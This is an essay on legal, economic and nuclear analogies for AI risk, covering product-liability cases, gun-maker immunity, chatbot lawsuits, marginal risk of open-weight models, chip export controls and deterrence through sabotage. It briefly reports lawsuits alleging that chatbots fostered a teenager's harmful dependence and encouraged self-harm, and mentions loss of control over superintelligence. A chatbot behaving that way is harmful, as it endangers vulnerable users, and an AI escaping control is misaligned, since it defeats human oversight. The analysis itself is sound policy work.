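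An American court applied similar reasoning to a jar of medicine in 1852. A New York dealer named Winchester had sold belladonna, a deadly poison, in a jar labelled as dandelion extract, a mild remedy. The jar passed through two druggists before Mary Ann Thomas took a dose on her doctor's advice and nearly died. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester*, the jury awarded $800. Winchester appealed, arguing that he had never dealt with her. At the time, a careless seller was usually liable only to the direct buyer.

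In *Thomas v Winchester*, Chief Judge Ruggles accepted the rule that a maker of ordinary goods owes a duty only to the person he contracts with. For example, if a smith shoes a horse badly and it throws someone who hired it from its owner, the smith owes the rider nothing, because his only duty is to the owner. Ruggles thought poison was different. Death or serious injury was the "almost inevitable" result of Winchester's false label on a jar of poison, and it was likely to fall on a distant customer rather than the druggists who traded the jar. He compared Winchester to a man who puts a loaded gun into the hands of a child.

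This smith had done bad work, and nobody had chosen to cause the harm. He escaped liability because the victim had no contract with him, which has nothing to do with the blacksmith argument. Courts later stopped requiring such a contract.

They did so one product at a time:

| Case | Product | Was the maker or supplier liable to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | Mislabelled poison | Yes |
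| *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) | Balance wheel of a circular saw | No |
| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | Steam boiler that exploded | No |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | Painter's scaffold | Yes |
| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | Coffee urn that exploded | Yes |
| *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) | Car with a weak wheel | Yes |

The legal scholar Edward Levi made this line of cases a main example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In his account, judges notice a likeness between two cases and find a phrase for it, such as "imminently dangerous". For a while they use the phrase to classify new things, but each decision also changes the category. Eventually the category includes a coffee urn but excludes a steam boiler, and someone replaces the phrase because it no longer explains the decisions.

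The last case in the table is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Donald MacPherson was driving his new Buick when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and he was thrown out. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, and it argued that makers owed duties to strangers only for things made to injure or destroy, such as poisons, explosives and weapons. Benjamin Cardozo replied that scaffolds and coffee urns are not made to destroy anything. He asked instead whether a product was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". If it was, and the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again, the maker had to take care. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, so a defective wheel was dangerous, and had given it three seats, which would almost certainly be used by people other than the dealer.

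Cardozo remarked that some of the illustrations in the 1852 judgment "might be rejected to-day". Ruggles's example of a badly built wagon is hard to reconcile with a ruling about a badly built car, and the same is probably true of his example of the smith's horse.

In Hesse and Bartha's terms, the judges had listed similarities for decades before Cardozo stated the connection that mattered, which is that a maker's carelessness predictably endangers someone who can't check the product. A gun and a car with a rotten wheel share that connection but have little else in common.

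Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable firm, which had supplied 80,000 of them without a known fault, but Cardozo held that Buick should have inspected it anyway. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model must test its chatbot, however good the supplier's reputation is. Cardozo left open whether the wheel firm would have been liable as well. He hesitated because the maker of the finished car should normally catch the fault, and his judgment required only "ordinary and simple tests" of the car. It is much less clear that such tests would reveal a language model's faults, so there is more reason than in Buick's case to consider whether the supplier should be liable too.

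### When the user is a criminal

None of these cases involved a deliberate crime. The poison and the car were faulty goods. The gun in *Dixon v Bell* worked normally, and the owner's mistake was to let a child have it. People who compare AI with guns, however, are usually thinking of someone who deliberately uses a working product to do harm.

Judges have been much more reluctant to make gun manufacturers pay for illegal shootings. In 2001 the New York Court of Appeals, which had decided both the poison case and the Buick case, held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* that gun makers owed the victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns.

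In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm that a third party causes by criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It has six exceptions. A victim can still sue a seller convicted of transferring a gun knowing it would be used for certain crimes, or one who supplied it to a person the seller should have known was likely to misuse it. Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty. People can sue over a defect in a gun that injured someone in ordinary use, unless the shooter was committing a crime. The attorney general can enforce certain federal gun laws. Finally, the predicate exception allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation caused the harm.

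So Congress still allowed suits like *Dixon v Bell* and MacPherson's, but barred most suits over a non-defective gun that was lawfully sold and later used by a criminal.

Mexico tested the last exception in 2021, when it sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that they had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. Mexico has a single gun shop, and its government says that as many as 90 per cent of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. It alleged that the manufacturers knowingly supplied rogue dealers, failed to police their distributors, and designed guns to appeal to the cartels, including a pistol bearing the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

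In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that Mexico had not shown that the gun manufacturers aided a crime. To aid a crime, a company must take part in it and want it to happen. An ordinary merchant doesn't meet that test merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. Mexico had shown at most that the manufacturers were indifferent. They sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico hadn't identified the rogue dealers or shown that the manufacturers knew who they were.

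Kagan contrasted this with a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It also gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy, after federal officials had warned it that doctors were using its drugs illegally.

The manufacturers' lawyer, Noel Francisco, told Bloomberg Law (*Gunmakers Shielded From Mexico Lawsuit, Supreme Court Rules*) that the Court had agreed they were "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product". The ruling is narrower than this suggests. The Court held that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the companies aided crimes, so the Act protected them, and it did not need to decide whether they had been careless. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), a comment in the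 Harvard Law Review, gives the case for letting such suits proceed: a company has little incentive to reduce harm to outsiders if the harmful activity is profitable, and lawsuits can make the company bear the cost.

An AI developer accused of aiding a swindler could cite Kagan's point about merchants. But the swindler's victim would more likely sue the developer for negligence, and no equivalent of the 2005 Act blocks that claim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that with so little regulation, ordinary tort law is most of what governs the development of advanced AI. Someone who argues that AI developers should be immune because gun makers are immune is ignoring the statute that creates much of that immunity.

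They could argue that Congress should pass a similar law for AI. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the outcome in Mexico's case, wrote that the Act reflects a view that the democratic process, not litigation, should set the terms of gun control. That is a reason to prefer legislation to lawsuits, but it doesn't support opposing both.

### Who can pay, and who can prevent the harm

Economists instead ask which rule would prevent the most harm at the least cost. They often start with Ronald Coase's idea that if people could bargain freely and at no cost, it wouldn't matter much whom the law made liable, because they would divide the cost among themselves. For example, if gun shops had to pay for every shooting committed with a gun they sold, they could require each buyer to take out insurance. Insurers would charge risky buyers more and turn some away, so the cost would pass to the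 buyers.

The bargain fails if the law makes only the shooter pay. Someone who kills a dozen people is usually what lawyers call judgment-proof: he can't compensate the families, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter him. Compulsory insurance for gun owners doesn't solve this, because a thief won't buy any. But a shop that has to pay for harm done with guns stolen from it has a reason to buy better locks.

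Under the resulting rule, who should be liable depends on the size of the harm. A large company should be liable when users could do far more damage than they could ever pay for, since it can pay and can pass on the cost. If the harms are small, the user should usually be liable, because the user can avoid them most cheaply. So two people may disagree about whether AI developers should be liable only because they disagree about how much damage AI can do.

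The rule favours big companies over small ones. It could also make guns too expensive if gun shops had to pay for murders but nobody paid them for the robberies that armed shopkeepers deter. People dispute how large that benefit is, but the same problem arises with any product that benefits people other than its buyers. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and it can take those wider benefits into account.

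The rule stops working for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a far worse one could easily have happened. If an accident had a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people, the developer would pay a tenth of the damages for those deaths. This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, but courts would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of a disaster that didn't happen, with billions of dollars depending on the estimate.

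Ramakrishnan worries that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for new dangers or telling anyone about them, even though society relies on them to find those dangers. He concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation that lets government or independent experts check what developers are doing.

The economic argument for maker liability applies poorly to open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away has no price to which it can add the cost of liability, and no continuing contract through which it could require insurance. Making it pay for every misuse might end free releases. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much misuse the releases cause.

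### The first lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known suits against AI companies so far resemble MacPherson's more than Mexico's. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service where users talk to chatbot characters, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life in 2024. She alleged that the service had drawn him into a harmful dependence on its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

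The parents of Adam Raine, who took his own life at sixteen, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son instead of steering him towards help. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of the product. It pointed out that its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

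This is close to the blacksmith argument, used as a legal defence. It is harder to make here than in the original story, because the user was also the victim. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a practice has presumably thought of it. OpenAI can still argue, in answer to a negligence claim, that its warnings and safeguards were reasonable.

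Another possible defence is that the AI acted by itself. A California law that took effect in 2026 bars this defence for companies that developed or used the AI system. The same rule would bar the defence of the manufacturer in Axbom's story, who said his hammer had a mind of its own. Ramakrishnan thinks the law should go further. If a model behaves much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, he thinks the injured person should be able to go before a jury without more evidence that the developer was careless.

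### Open-weight models as guns

Both Character Technologies and OpenAI ran their models on computers they controlled. The comparison with guns is more common for open-weight models, whose developers give up that control. *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* (Lee, 2025), a short essay by a student in Seoul prompted by Meta's release of its Llama 3 model, likens the release to "handing out programmable weapons". It calls for rules like those for weapons to cover models that can manipulate or deceive, including national licences above some threshold of capability.

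Lee himself points out that the authorities can trace a gun, license its owner and take it away, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Another difference is that each gun has to be manufactured, while a single upload can supply any number of people. These differences make a dangerous model worse than a gun, but they don't help to show that a given model is dangerous, since they also apply to a downloadable chess program.

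The usual reply is that open-weight models are general-purpose software, like the browsers and word processors in Howard's argument. Most people who download one want to write code, translate documents or do research. These legitimate uses matter even though Cardozo refused to confine liability to things made to destroy, because he was dealing with careless manufacture. Fitting a sound wheel sacrifices nothing of value, whereas refusing to release a model takes it away from honest users as well as criminals.

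But being general-purpose doesn't make a product harmless. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them for someone repairing a system and for someone breaking into it. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's claim, in April 2026, that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If anyone could download a model like that, its harmless uses wouldn't be much reassurance.

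In 2024, both sides made these arguments about SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", and be able to shut down the models under their control. Critical harms included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million from, for example, a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

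Andrew Ng opposed the bill with an argument like Howard's about general-purpose tools. He argued that the maker of an electric motor can't guarantee that nobody will build it into a guided bomb. Other opponents feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they might be held liable for what strangers did with modified versions. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. It also placed responsibility for a modified model on anyone who had spent $10 million or more modifying it.

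Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not include the earlier bill's general duty of care.

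A lesser-known clause of SB 1047 dealt with the disagreement better than either comparison did. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. Under that clause, a developer wouldn't have been liable if a criminal had obtained from its model only information he could have found in a library book.

### Marginal risk

The clause is in effect about a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, centres on this idea. It proposes that anyone who warns of a misuse should first describe the threat, then estimate how often it already happens and how well existing defences work. Only then should they ask what open models add and how hard that would be to defend against. The paper applies these steps to earlier studies of misuse,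 from phishing to biological weapons, and finds that most had skipped some of them.

Suppose that N people attempt some crime in a year, a share p of them succeed, and each success does harm H. The yearly harm is N × p × H. If we mark the world without the model 0 and the world with it 1, the marginal risk is

N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀

All the numbers in the following example are invented. They concern a fraud that costs the victim $100,000 each time it succeeds.

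| Invented scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Yearly harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $2.0 million | – |
| The model makes fraudsters more effective | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| It also attracts more fraudsters | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Defenders use it too and stop 40% of the frauds | 1,500 | 1.8% | 27 | $2.7 million | $0.7 million |

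The model added 7 of the 27 frauds in the last row, since 20 would have happened anyway. Blaming it for all 27 overstates the harm, while looking only at the success rate, which fell from 2 per cent to 1.8, makes the model seem to have improved things. The result also depends on what would be available without the model. Releasing it may add almost no frauds if an equally capable model is already free to download, but it may add a good many if the alternative is a hosted model that refuses most fraudsters.

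Marginal risk also depends on the size of each harm. If the same seven extra successes each caused $100 million in damage, the marginal risk would be $700 million a year. A small improvement in a criminal's chances can therefore be tolerable for petty fraud but not for an attack that kills thousands.

A hammer has a marginal risk near zero. People who call an open-weight model a gun assume that its marginal risk is large, and those who call it a word processor assume that it's small, so neither comparison can be used to establish how large the risk is.

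### Measuring the difference

Hong and colleagues tried to measure part of it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For about eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. One group could use AI language models, and the other had to rely on the internet.

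In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

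That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect and a large help. If we applied it to the invented fraud as an illustration, the 20 successes would become 28, but the true number could plausibly be anything from 15 to 52. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could still matter if the harm were great enough. The trial measured only the change in success rates, so we can't tell from it whether AI would lead more people to try.

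AI models have improved since then, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. For newer models we have mostly the developers' own assessments, published in system cards. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

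The card and the trial are compatible because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using older models, while Anthropic was describing what a newer model could do for people who already have money and skill. Anthropic has an interest in how its products look, but that could lead it to exaggerate their power as easily as to play down their danger. Its statement is about the model without safeguards, which it doesn't offer to the public. Users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards through further training, so before releasing one, a developer needs to estimate the marginal risk of the version without safeguards.

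## Nuclear weapons as a comparison for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body to oversee the most powerful AI systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that great powers can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, much as they have deterred one another from nuclear war. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

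People compare AI to nuclear weapons to support at least four claims: that AI could kill on a similar scale, that governments can control its spread, that rivals can deter each other, and that an international body can inspect it. These claims rely on different facts about nuclear weapons. For example, inspectors need something they can measure, while deterrence requires each side to be able to hurt the other. Any of the claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs to be tested separately.

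### What researchers use the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned both AI and terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She also checked the references in those works for others. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded any that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties cover AI weapons.

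The writers she reviewed mostly cite the same similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and affect the balance of power between states. Many writers base the comparison mainly on the size of the possible harm. They also largely agree on the differences. AI is mostly software, it advances much faster than nuclear technology did, and private companies rather than governments lead its development. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the destructive power of an atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima.

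Hatz argues that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require a close similarity, in reply to critics who often conclude from these differences that it is useless. Some use theories of deterrence and arms races to describe rivalry over AI. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined features of an arms race and a patent race, and found that safety work can increase the danger if it encourages people to deploy immature systems sooner. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Old nuclear proposals also make bold new ones for AI easier to discuss. For example, American officials once seriously suggested giving an international authority a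 monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

Hatz is right about these uses. One real case is enough to show that governments can consider a radical plan, and we can learn something about software from a policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software. But none of this shows whether AI could kill millions of people or whether inspectors could prevent it. Her method also favours the comparison, because she looked for people who had found lessons in it, so her review can't show how often it misleads them. Some of those people are cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control the bomb, point out that they had only one case.

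### Could AI kill on a similar scale?

A nuclear bomb kills so many people because of a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split other nuclei. If each fission causes k more on average, there are kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. When k is 2, about 80 generations split a kilogram of uranium, which releases nearly as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. This takes less than a millionth of a second.

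Nothing like a nuclear explosion happens in a data centre, so an AI system would have to kill in some other way. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss several, including engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. Each has its own causes and obstacles. To find out whether a model can help a novice make a virus, researchers have to run trials like that of Hong and colleagues, and they can't predict the result from the history of Hiroshima.

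Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, says that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. The comparison explains clearly what he fears, but it would be circular as an argument because it assumes the consequences that are in dispute.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI is now at a stage similar to nuclear physics in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. It is much weaker evidence that today's sceptics are wrong, since people remember it only because Szilard's idea worked. Szilard had also specified that he needed an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. In 1939 physicists in Paris and New York measured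 the neutrons from uranium and found that it might meet this requirement.

A chain reaction is a better comparison for AI systems that help to build their successors. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that each generation of AI can help to design the next, so that whoever leads may become hard to catch. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round k times as large. If k is ½, the rounds add up to only twice the first, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If k stays at 1 or above, they add up without limit. The comparison shows why k is worth measuring, but we can't get its value for AI from the comparison. People dispute that value, and it may change from one round to the next.

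Geneticists are another possible comparison, besides the atomic scientists. In 1974 biologists who had learned to combine the DNA of different species called for a pause in some of their own experiments, because they feared creating new diseases. They resumed under safety rules, and the outbreaks they feared didn't happen, perhaps partly because of those precautions. Even so, an outsider who had only the scientists' warnings to go on would have had trouble telling this case from that of the atomic scientists.

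### Can governments control who gets it?

Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs, and separating it takes a specialized plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it means processing intensely radioactive fuel. Inspectors can therefore watch the material instead of everyone who understands the physics.

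The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which would need more processing first, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

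Inspectors audit a plant much as an accountant audits a shop. They calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

Here B is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and E is what the inspectors find at the end. If a plant begins with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should end with 190. If the inspectors find 188, then 2 kilograms are missing, or a quarter of a significant quantity. The inspectors know they have to explain the difference, which may be due to plutonium stuck in the pipes or slightly inaccurate scales.

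An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because less plutonium remains in the store. A thief who copies a trained model leaves the original behind, so an audit would find nothing missing. Expecting audits to work the same way for models is the kind of mistake physicists made when they treated heat as a fluid and assumed that, like a fluid, it is conserved.

Chips are a better match for plutonium. A chip can't be in two places at once, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track these chips by following shipments, keeping inventories and building in features that report a chip's location. But Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for controlling computing hardware, also see limits to the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and releasing a trained model has no nuclear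 equivalent.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to produce? | Yes | Yes | Hard to train but easy to copy |
| Does the owner lose what a thief takes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How much does a dangerous project need? | A nearly fixed amount | An amount that falls as methods improve | One copy, and chips to run it on |
| Does it give off radiation? | Yes | No | No |

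The difference in the third row is a serious problem for any treaty that limits chips. The physics behind the 8 kilograms doesn't change, but better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit that is strict enough today may be far too loose in three years.

### Four years and four months

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one just over four years later, on August 29, 1949. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, by an average of four months and 8 points on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

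Open-weight models' four-month lag is about a twelfth of the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American bomb, and in one way this ratio understates the difference. Soviet spies had obtained much of the bomb's design by 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium. Their work gave the bomb to one more government, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download a finished open-weight model once it catches up.

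In other ways the comparison exaggerates how quickly AI spreads. Whether a bomb explodes is a yes-or-no result, but Epoch's index combines results from many tests, so an open model may be further behind, or less far, in the few abilities that matter most for security, such as finding flaws in software. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch's range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Developers may also keep their best systems to themselves for a while, and a lag measured from release dates doesn't count that time.

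Having one nuclear weapon also doesn't mean having many. In 1949 the United States had about 170 bombs, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to make them. Similarly, a country with a copy of a powerful AI model needs many chips to run thousands of copies at once. So chip controls may limit what a government can do with a model even after failing to prevent the government from getting it.

### Selling chips to China

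Shortly before Amodei spoke at Davos, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei called the sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his essay six days later, he added that the sellers were like someone who boasts that the US is winning because Boeing made the missile casings.

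He argues in the essay that chips and the tools for making them are the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI, and that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. He expects those same years to be the critical period. He fears that a Chinese government with the most powerful AI could make its rule at home permanent and overpower other countries.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the comparison "lunacy" in an interview that April with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that chips might be more like enriched uranium, which has both peaceful and military uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy" and said that Nvidia sells chips, not uranium, and that China can produce its own chips. He added that one might as well make the argument about electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that he also criticized the comparison with atomic bombs in a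 guest lecture at Stanford.

Huang is right that a chip isn't a weapon and that most of its uses are ordinary. But even if China can make its own chips, the case for selling it more depends on how much the sales add to what it would have anyway. North Korea can make nuclear weapons, and that wouldn't excuse selling it more. Huang and Patel disagreed about how much the chip sales would add. Patel said that Huawei's chip had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. Huang replied that China could use twice as many and had plenty of electricity to run them. When Patel asked why Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, Huang said that they were better. They may well be, but better chips would add more to what China has.

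He also argues that if Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei will grow, and programmers around the world may end up writing software for Chinese chips. There is no similar concern that refusing to sell nuclear weapons to North Korea would help it dominate a world market for them. Amodei's comparison therefore leaves out a consideration that bears directly on whether to sell chips to China.

Canada's supply of a research reactor to India is a closer comparison for the chip sales. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Like an AI chip, the reactor had real civilian uses but could later be turned to military ones. The case supports some of Amodei's caution without equating a chip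 with a bomb. Unlike the comparison with selling warheads to North Korea, it also suggests a middle course of selling chips under conditions that someone can enforce.

It is also unclear what the controls achieve. Amodei said that the US was many years ahead in making chips. According to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind said the same week that China's technology was only months behind. Both could be right, since a country can be far behind in chips and close behind in AI models. Opponents of export controls can argue that a lead of years in chips has produced a lead of only months in AI, though supporters can answer that without the controls there might be no lead at all.

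Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would buy them. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, which Amodei was criticizing, is also a major investor in Anthropic.

### Can rivals deter each other?

Under mutual assured destruction, each side keeps enough nuclear weapons safe, in submarines for instance, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

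Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, endangers its rivals. If it succeeds, it can dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by secretly corrupting its training, attacking its computers or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Because each country expects this, none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They propose that governments make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

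Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that a state can deter an attack by convincing its adversary either that the attack will probably fail or that the consequences will be unacceptable. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of unacceptable consequences, while MAIM relies mainly on the expectation of failure.

A little algebra shows why that matters. Let W be what a country gains if its project succeeds, D what it loses if its rivals stop the project, and s the chance that they stop it. The country does better to hold back if sD is greater than (1 − s)W, which means

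s > W / (W + D)

Suppose, for illustration, that W is 100. If the rivals can only wreck some computers, so that D is 10, they need at least a 91 per cent chance of success to deter the project. If they can threaten a loss of 1,000, as in a nuclear war, a 10 per cent chance is enough. To deter the project, rivals therefore have to be very likely to succeed at sabotage or threaten something much worse.

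Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project may not be reliable. To stop a project in time, a government has to find it, judge how close it is to success, and do damage that its owners can't quickly repair. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but nobody has agreed on the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence also won't see any reason to attack.

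*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising on the whole, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently rather than just slow it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

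Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a weapon in secret. These cases suggest that governments are often reluctant to attack, and that a country may respond to an attack by hiding its next attempt. Neither case shows that sabotage of AI would fail, and a huge data centre is harder to hide than a small laboratory.

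It would be difficult to tell whether MAIM was working. If no government sabotages another's AI project, that may be because deterrence has restrained them all, or because none is alarmed enough to act. Historians have the same difficulty judging whether nuclear deterrence has prevented war.

AI could also weaken the nuclear deterrence that the proposal is modeled on. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Amodei, think that advanced AI might find the submarines that guarantee retaliation. Amodei adds that a government might use AI to blind the satellites that detect launches, or to take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it an obvious moment to retaliate.

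### Could an international body inspect AI?

Supporters of an IAEA for AI want it to set safety standards, carry out research and check that countries keep their promises. The IAEA can check compliance because it can take measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

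Inspectors have no such instrument for AI. The same computers can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet prove what a model will do. Fujimoto and Benz list other obstacles: private companies lead the work, and AI may change greatly during negotiations. They still use the nuclear comparison, partly because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify, and partly because, they say, AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions are a good reason to explain arms control with nuclear examples, but they aren't evidence that arms control would work for AI.

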